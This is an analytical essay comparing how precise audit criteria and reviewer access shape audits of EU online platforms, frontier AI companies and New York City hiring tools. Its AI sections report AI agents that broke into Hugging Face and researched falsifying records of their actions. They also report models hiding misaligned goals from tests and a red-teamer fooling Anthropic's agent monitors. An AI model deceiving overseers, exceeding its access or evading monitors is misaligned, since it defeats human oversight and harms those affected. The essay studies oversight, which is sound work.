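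Article 26(2) is narrow but not very precise. It doesn't specify how visible the label must be or whether the tool must work on both the website and the mobile app. EY noticed that people uploading videos through YouTube's mobile app could not declare them as commercial in the way desktop users could, but it still judged YouTube compliant, with a recommendation. Another competent auditor could have failed YouTube on the same facts.

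### Detailed instructions for an open-ended duty

Audits of the systemic risk duties were shallow, even though auditors had more instructions for these duties than for most others. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements the DSA, lists many matters for auditors to examine under the risk duties, but largely leaves them to choose suitable methods for transparency reports.

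The auditor must look at how the platform identified each risk and considered its probability and severity, which sources of information it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also test the platform's internal controls, evaluate the work of its compliance officers, and compare how the platform addressed each risk before and after introducing a mitigation measure.

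These instructions make the auditor's procedure more precise but leave the platform's duty as open-ended as before. An auditor who has followed every step still has to decide whether the risk assessment was "appropriate" and whether the mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the regulation has no threshold for either judgement.

Most of the instructions also concern how the platform carried out its assessment. Holznagel concedes that this could support the view that auditors only have to review the process. He rejects that view because the DSA asks auditors to assess whether a company complied with the law, not just the steps it took to try to comply. His legal argument is persuasive, especially since the regulation does ask whether mitigation is effective. But the regulation contains enough procedural work that an auditor who wanted to avoid controversy could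 do very little else.

The rules also let cautious auditors avoid testing algorithms. Auditors must always analyse information about algorithmic systems, but they only have to test a system if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. For the risk duties, these doubts are supposed to come from a review of the controls and documents. A platform with tidy paperwork may therefore never face a test, even if its algorithm has problems. Holznagel argues that research, press coverage and whistleblowers had already given auditors ample reason for doubt about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The regulation also allowed auditors to test these systems without such doubts.

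More substantive tests were feasible. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) propose that auditors draw a sample of content for each risk and have at least two people classify every item independently. Snapchat similarly takes daily random samples for its own risk assessment to estimate how much content breaks its rules or the law, with a stated margin of error of 5%. An auditor could repeat that exercise and compare the results. Somebody would still have to decide how much harmful content is too much, but they would have a measured amount to judge.

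### Benchmarks set by the company

Under the DSA, a platform first gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. The platform is therefore explaining what the law's vague words mean, as well as its own.

In the Facebook audit, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added "Management's definition" where Meta had supplied one. The contract between the two companies stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no instance in the report where EY interpreted the DSA substantively or explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

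Platforms also defined the same words differently. The DSA requires the setting that changes a user's recommendations to be "directly and easily accessible". *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that Facebook took this to mean intuitive and easy-to-find entry points. Snap took it to mean that the tools were available to all users, while Pinterest's definition involved a pop-up and one-click access, so a platform that passed under Snap's definition might have failed under Pinterest's. TikTok redacted its definition from the published report.

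A company's definition can also reduce coverage. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors used users' stated age as the test of reasonable certainty. This makes the duty precise and easy to check, but it excludes children who lie about their age, and they are probably among those who most need the ban's protection.

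EY's reluctance to interpret the law is partly reasonable. During the consultation on the regulation, large audit firms warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make audits harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpreted the law would sometimes disagree, as courts do, but he considers this useful while the meaning of a new law is unsettled. He also thinks the regulation only requires auditors to use compatible metrics and leaves them free to reject a company's reading of the law. The regulation does let auditors make a fairly mild objection, by criticising a benchmark in a comment while still giving a positive conclusion.

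Benchmarks that companies set for themselves have some value once they are public. YouTube chose its own four-day benchmark, and EY still found that YouTube missed it for 14% of its submissions. Facebook's report revealed that the company treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks the user's content for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Regulators and critics can now challenge the number, although EY did not.

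### Same duty, different depth

The DSA requires platforms to let users select and modify how a recommender system chooses content for them. An auditor can check that the setting exists, or change it and see whether the recommendations change. The second check reveals far more, because the setting may have very little effect on the recommendations.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors handled this duty and two others at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For YouTube, EY reported that it had inspected the recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the user's choices had an effect. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that the setting was available and easy to reach. Chapman regards the YouTube test as the most robust of the recommender audits he examined, although EY did not report how large the effect was.

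EY applied the same sentence of the law to YouTube and Facebook in the same audit round, yet it reported a deeper test for YouTube. Neither the wording of the duty nor a general difference between audit firms can explain this. Google may have given EY better material to work with, or different EY teams may have planned the work differently, but the published reports don't show which.

At TikTok, KPMG said it could not gather enough evidence to confirm that changing the settings had worked properly throughout the period. TikTok had kept changing its recommender systems, and KPMG could not assess all the changes. Chapman reports that at X, FTI planned some substantive testing of the recommender system but did not carry it out because it lacked the audit resources.

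Solarova and colleagues observed that auditors who acknowledged limits on what they could test tended to reach less favourable conclusions than auditors who made confident claims without supporting figures. For example, EY said it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but published no accuracy rate. Solarova and colleagues describe TikTok's conclusions as negative, but Zornetta's table lists no negative conclusions for TikTok. It lists 11 items on which TikTok was partly compliant and six on which KPMG withheld a verdict. Four audits are also too few to establish a general pattern. But if acknowledging limits does lead to less favourable conclusions, auditors who want to please their clients have a reason to say less about what they could not test.

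EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. Recommender systems are one of the main ways a platform might amplify disinformation or encourage addictive use, so a systemic risk audit with this exclusion leaves out much of the subject.

### How X replaced a critical auditor

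The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risk. Most auditors would have withheld their conclusions on the duties under investigation. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors to do this in many cases because the Commission might have relevant evidence that the auditor had not seen. EY withheld conclusions on 14 items at Facebook for this reason, although it said Meta had cooperated fully. The 14 items included precise duties, such as sending moderation decisions to the database, as well as the open-ended duties on risk.

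FTI, which is not one of the large accounting firms, did give an opinion, concluding that X had failed to comply with Articles 34(2) and 35(1). Among other things, it criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online while limiting how widely they spread. X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts online might create risk.

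No rule required FTI to examine both effects of that policy. Because the duty was open-ended, FTI could apply it to a choice the DSA's drafters had not anticipated, which a fixed checklist might well have omitted. This is the best example in the 19 audits of an auditor using vague wording to look further.

However, several of FTI's other criticisms relied on the more precise parts of the duty. Article 34(2) lists factors that every platform must consider, including its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices. FTI could therefore point to a listed factor and show that X had not assessed it properly. Albert cautions that FTI mostly found procedural failures, so even this audit did not measure how much harm X was causing.

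X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The last concern had some basis, because FTI had found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission had reached the opposite view in its preliminary charges. Auditors who give an opinion during an investigation do risk being contradicted. Still, X used uncertainty about a duty to justify ignoring a finding that it had breached that duty, and a more precise duty would have made this response harder to defend.

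For the second round of audits, published in late November 2025, X replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and followed the group's guidance by withholding conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X. The public therefore got no opinion on X's risk management, after a critical one from FTI the year before. X had good reason to expect that BDO would be less critical, but the switch doesn't by itself prove that X was punishing FTI, since the DSA allows platforms to change auditors and regular changes can protect an auditor's independence.

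AliExpress was the only other platform of the 19 to change its auditor between the two rounds. Zornetta cites a December 2025 audit of AliExpress by FTI, which suggests that FTI gained that client after losing X. If so, a critical report did not prevent FTI from winning other audit work. The report may still have led to the loss of a major client, and the other auditors will have noticed.

The X case suggests only that an auditor willing to interpret a vague duty can reach a critical finding, but has little protection when the company disputes the interpretation. A precise duty would give the auditor a stronger defence, because the company would find it harder to blame the finding on the auditor's opinion, but it would not have stopped X from hiring a different auditor.

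### What else could explain the pattern

The contrast between precise and open-ended duties suggests that precision matters, but the duties also differ in subject. The precise ones mostly concern documents, figures and visible features of a website, while the open-ended ones concern effects on society, which would be hard to audit under any wording. Even if a rule defined exactly how much harm to civic debate was acceptable, the auditor would still have to measure that harm.

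Many of the duties were also new, and auditors had no earlier reports to learn from. The Commission's audit regulation entered into force on 22 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegated regulation laying down rules on the performance of audits*. The first audited period was already well under way by then. Auditors might become more ambitious as they gain experience. The second round could have tested this, but Albert offered only an initial look at it, and BDO withheld its conclusions because of the investigation, a reason that more experience will not remove. If the platforms keep to the same timetable, they will publish the third round of reports in late November 2026.

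The Commission's open investigations are a separate problem because they focused heavily on the risk duties. Auditors withheld a total of 53 conclusions about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress because of these investigations. Nobody can tell how closely the auditors would have examined systemic risk on those four platforms without the investigations.

Payment by the audited company could also make auditors cautious, probably more so where the law leaves room for judgement. Auditors can show a client the calculation when a number in a transparency report is wrong, but if they consider a risk assessment inadequate, they have to defend an opinion to the company that decides whether to hire them again. FTI still criticised X, which was paying it, so payment doesn't make a critical audit impossible.

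The public versions of the reports contain redactions, and some technical procedures may appear only in confidential annexes, so auditors may have tested the open-ended duties more thoroughly than outsiders can see. The reports are also vague about sampling, although the regulation requires auditors to justify their sample sizes and methods. In the audits that Annabell compared, EY mentioned samples for three platforms but did not give the sample sizes, so readers cannot work out how likely EY was to miss a fault.

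## What outside reviewers have checked at frontier AI companies

The auditors of online platforms had a legal right to see the platforms' data, but reviewers at frontier AI companies usually have to negotiate for access. According to Brundage and colleagues, the companies grant it through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Two reviews may therefore differ because the reviewers were allowed to see different things, regardless of what the companies had promised. These differences in access make the effect of wording harder to isolate, but they also provide some evidence about the effect of access itself. The platform audits could not provide that evidence because access was the same for every duty.

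### How specific the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in the twelve published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and derived 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is that the company states, at least qualitatively, the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

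On each criterion, a company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework omits the subject, 25% means it has sparse detail, and 75% means it has substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores within four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The four areas count equally towards the overall score.

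The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. Audits fall under governance, where scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best governance provisions from all its peers would score 75%, so companies could make much more specific promises.

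These scores measure precision only indirectly. A framework with a few very precise promises would still lose most of its marks for the subjects it left out, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean an auditor could test a third of its promises. The scores also cover only what companies have written. A company could score well for promising a third-party audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results.

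SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came second on governance with 38%. The researchers disclose this involvement and published the reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's scores.

Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

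### Anthropic's two kinds of outside review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for a compliance review and something close to an adequacy review.

Anthropic will hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This compliance review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Many of the procedures are precise enough to check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. It must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and update its board every quarter on any allegations that staff have broken the policy. A reviewer could verify all of this from publication dates, distribution lists and board papers.

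The policy also includes a plan to keep Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now. A reviewer who looks only at procedures doesn't have to find out whether those safeguards would stop anyone. This gap exists because Anthropic chose to exclude outcomes from the review, not because the procedures are worded precisely. It could have asked the same reviewer to test the safeguards too. Precision probably makes the exclusion less noticeable, because the reviewer will still have plenty to check and can reach a firm verdict.

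Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the compliance review. On its web page about the policy, last updated in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes no completed third-party compliance review, but it does describe one it conducted itself in 2024. It found that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The missing techniques are the more serious problem, because leaving them out could make a dangerous model look safer than it is, but Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. A procedural reviewer would easily catch the late evaluations, but would catch the missing techniques only if a written procedure required them.

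The adequacy review, an external review of the Risk Reports, has much more open-ended criteria. Reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its main claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons, and they judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

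Anthropic has to commission this review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps govern the company) judges that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. An auditor could easily confirm that none of them had made this judgement, but would not learn whether the redactions hid anything important.

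The Trust can also request a review itself. The commentator Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 Risk Report.

### Three reviews without a precise standard

METR has nevertheless reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. It began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). In 2026 it reviewed two reports on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that the model might automate scientific research, including AI research.

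The third review in the table took place at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two of the three researchers on the investigation came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

| | Sabotage review (Anthropic) | Automated research review (Anthropic) | Hugging Face investigation (OpenAI) |
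|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions very low? | Is the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low, and does the evidence show it? | Seven factual questions about what the agents did and why |
| Access | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, monitoring results, survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, the agents' messages, conversations with nine researchers |
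| Duration | Three weeks, February to March 2026 | About seven weeks, March to April 2026 | Six days on site, July to August 2026 |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact sensitive information or veto the review; METR reworded one minor point | Same rights; no redactions | Could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the report's evidence inadequate | Agents cooperated on a large scale and researched ways to falsify records of their actions |

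None of these reviews tested compliance with a precise commitment. In the sabotage review, METR broke Anthropic's argument into 15 claims, rated the reasoning behind each, and found significant problems with eight. It rejected none, but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and METR thought this could have made the results look better than they should.

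Private correspondence also changed METR's view of some of the evidence in ways that reading the report alone would not have. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious tasks when told to. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

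The review of automated research looked more closely at one piece of evidence, a survey of 16 employees on which Anthropic mainly relied. The employees estimated how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that an employee who gave this answer might have thought the chance was almost zero or almost 50%. The survey's title and opening statement also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

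Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five employees had initially chosen a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no and said it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

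If Anthropic had promised to survey at least 15 employees about each new model, a compliance reviewer would have counted 16 responses and passed the company. METR's criterion was the strength of Anthropic's reasoning, so it could ask whether the survey was any good. As with FTI's criticism of X, a vague criterion let the reviewer find a problem that it would probably have missed under a precise one.

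The reviews of Anthropic were limited in depth, though. METR judged the case Anthropic had prepared and received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR also agreed with Anthropic partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks or months without causing a major incident, which is evidence that needed no special access. In the second review, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's original evidence.

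Anthropic's right to veto the reviews is a more basic weakness. The company didn't use it, and a veto would have been hard to hide because METR could tell the public at any time that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let the company make redactions but not veto a review.

### More data for the same seven questions

The investigation at OpenAI is better evidence about access, because the researchers' access increased while their questions stayed the same. The researchers asked which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they cooperated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour.

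The researchers were originally going to spend two days on site. During their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simpler and much broader search. METR reports that the larger dataset led to substantial revisions. For example, the researchers had thought a word in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, but learned on their last visit that it was an agent's name.

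The broader data also let the researchers check for gaps. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The questions and the researchers were the same as before, so the wording can't explain the greater depth. But the researchers also had three times as many days on site as planned, so the extra access may not be the only reason.

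The outside researchers could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, and searching the training data for similar incidents. The researchers could describe in detail what the agents had done, but their limited access made it hard to explain how training had produced the behaviour.

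The reviewers had also agreed not to ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. This exclusion has much the same effect as the limit on Anthropic's compliance reviews. The reviewers examined the agents' behaviour in great depth, but their precise list of questions did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate.

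OpenAI also had considerable control over what the public saw. The researchers quoted over 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers had to paraphrase others. They said the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report.

METR took no payment for the work, although OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it knew companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this risk affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The admission suggests that an unpaid reviewer can have some of the same incentives as a paid auditor, since both depend on the company to invite them back.

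### Evaluators who work inside the company

Some evaluators now work inside a company for weeks at a time, an arrangement known as embedding. Agreements differ in what they allow these evaluators to see, test and publish.

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher, who had access to internal systems and played the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that covered this material would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

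This was a deeper test than either of the reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6. In the sabotage review, METR had recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring by attacking it, and that it extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, well beyond the roughly 10% of use then covered. METR could make these recommendations after reading documents and asking questions, but it had to try to fool the monitors to find out how easily someone could do so.

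Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI come with limits on information and interviews. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had far less time but received more data when they asked for it. The length of an evaluator's stay is therefore a poor indicator of how thorough the evaluation is, unless the agreement also states what the evaluator may examine and test.

Evaluators can test internal models without being embedded in a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. All four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could disclose.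 METR says they had no editorial control over the public report, however. These terms give evaluators more independence than a veto would, though a company can still keep the most damaging evidence private.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels partly to show how much an auditor relies on the company's word. At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At Level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the organisation more broadly. At Level 3, they assume even less. At Level 4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

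Brundage and colleagues consider Level 1 the highest level reached in current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think Levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet, because auditors lack some of the necessary technology and organisation.

The investigation at OpenAI had great depth but still fell well short of Level 4. The researchers read the agents' raw reasoning, which is about as detailed as evidence of an agent's behaviour can be, but they relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of redactions, and their random check made large gaps unlikely, though both datasets it compared came from OpenAI.

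Anthropic's survey supports Brundage and colleagues' proposal that auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's methods. The survey's lowest option covered every chance from 0 to 50%, and an auditor who accepted the survey as the right measure could have confirmed every answer without noticing this. METR proposed adding an option for a chance below 1%.

The main objection is that audits are hard to compare when auditors use different criteria. Ratings of safety frameworks already have this problem. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also rates AI companies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other ratings also count safety research and published test results. Both approaches are reasonable,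 but Meta appears to manage risk about as well as Google DeepMind under the first and much worse under the second.

METR's ratings also depend on its own judgement. It calls an issue "critical" only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion. In the review of automated research, METR wrote that without the outside evidence about Opus 4.6, it would likely have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues critical. A reviewer who gave that evidence less weight could have read the same documents and given Anthropic a worse result.

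Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process and write reports with a standard structure. This would show readers what each auditor looked for and how thoroughly. But two auditors at the same assurance level could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If auditors published their criteria, readers could at least tell whether two verdicts differed because of the companies or because of the criteria, although companies could then use the criteria to prepare for the audit.

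### Does depth follow precision or access?

The table sorts the reviews by criterion and access. Access is narrow if the reviewer saw only public documents, or documents and answers that the company supplied. It is wide if the reviewer could examine raw internal records or test internal systems or models.

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise criterion** | Stelling and colleagues' scoring of frameworks: stated policy only | No published case |
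| **Vague criterion, or none** | METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: the company's evidence and reasoning | METR's Frontier Risk Report, its test of Anthropic's monitoring and its investigation at OpenAI: raw records or the reviewers' own tests |

Some of these placements are debatable. The investigation at OpenAI had precise questions but no standard for deciding whether OpenAI had passed. Stelling and colleagues used detailed checklists, but they admit that reasonable evaluators might disagree about some scores.

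In this small set, the depth of a review tracked the reviewer's access more closely than the precision of its criteria. METR's criteria were open-ended in every review in the bottom row, but it went much deeper when it could examine records or run its own tests. The safety frameworks were also a poor guide to which companies would grant access. Meta and Google DeepMind scored only 15% and 12% on governance, but Meta and Google both let METR test internal models within months of those scores. Governance covers much more than external review, so this is only weak evidence that a company's written promises have little effect on access.

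There are only seven cases, and METR was involved in six of them, so the pattern may reflect METR as much as access. All six depended on the companies' cooperation, and a company might allow wide access only when it expects a tolerable result. The relationship is also partly true by definition, because a reviewer can't examine records that the company withholds. The cases do show that reviewers with wide access can produce detailed findings even without a precise commitment to test.

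No published review combines a precise commitment with wide access, so the existing reviews can't show whether precision would make wide access more useful. Anthropic's annual compliance review could become the first to combine them if the company gives the reviewer system logs as well as policy documents, and publishes the result.

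## Where precise standards stop covering the risk

Even if Anthropic gave its compliance reviewer every log it keeps, the reviewer would check only the commitments Anthropic had written down. A precise standard makes an auditor better at finding the failures it specifies, but often makes the auditor miss others. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many failures the standard specifies and how much better the auditor gets at finding them.

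### When a narrow audit finds more

Suppose an AI company's safeguards can fail in ten ways, all equally likely and equally harmful. A precise standard names four of them, and an auditor who tests for those four catches 90% of the cases. The auditor therefore catches

0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36% of all failures.

A second auditor works to an open-ended standard and can look for all ten failures. With less time for each and no agreed tests, this auditor catches only 20% of them. The precise audit is clearly better, although it does not cover six of the ten.

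Now suppose the company concentrates on preventing the four named failures because it knows the auditor will test for them. These become rarer, until they make up only 20% of all failures. The precise auditor now catches 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all failures, less than the open-ended auditor's 20%. It still finds nine in ten of the named failures, and will probably report that the company has improved.

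In general, the precise audit catches more when

*c* × *p* > *o*,

where *c* is coverage, *p* is the share of the named failures that the precise auditor catches, and *o* is the share of all failures that the open-ended auditor catches. With the rates above, precision wins as long as coverage stays above 0.20 / 0.90, or about 22%. If some failures are much worse than others, *c* should be the share of the expected harm, which is nearer to what the IAASB means by completeness than a count of failures would be.

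The share of failures caught can fall even when a company has fewer failures overall. If a company had 40 named failures and 60 others a year, and it prevented 25 of the named ones, the named share would fall from 40% to 20% (15 out of 75), while total failures would fall from 100 to 75. The harm comes when the company prevents named failures by taking staff and money away from the other six problems.

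Nobody has measured these three quantities for audits of frontier AI companies, but there is evidence that coverage is lost when drafters leave things out, companies adapt their conduct to the wording, measurements stop working, or models behave differently when tested.

### What New York's hiring audits leave out

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and its implementing rules specify the auditor's calculations in detail.

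The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

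For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a very different cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and eight are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, which an auditor could miss while following the rules exactly.

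The required categories also exclude age and disability, which federal law protects. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that a tool can disadvantage protected groups indirectly, for example through graduation year or speech patterns in a video interview. The rules don't require auditors to test whether a high score predicts good work. Auditors may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

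Auditors are free to do more than the required test. By law, a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" that test, and the rules describe their calculations as a minimum. Yet nearly all of the 116 bias audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected up to November 2024 covered only the required categories.

The prescribed arithmetic was also less precise than it looked. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow test data when there is too little real data, and a few auditors produced the scores with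 a random number generator, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats people.

Missing data is a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The auditor has to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose 25 more people in the example above had applied without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio 0.64. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

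### Who has to be audited

Local Law 144 is much vaguer about which tools need an audit. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets these conditions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

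For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might have no tool or might have decided its tool was exempt. They call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

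The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Results were less favourable in Gerchick and colleagues' later, larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That percentage is not directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' count of ratios, because a single audit can contain more than a dozen.

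In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city's enforcement was weak too, calling it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers on compliance, so it has some reason to stress the risks, but the figures are the Comptroller's.

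The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. In September 2026, it announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports.

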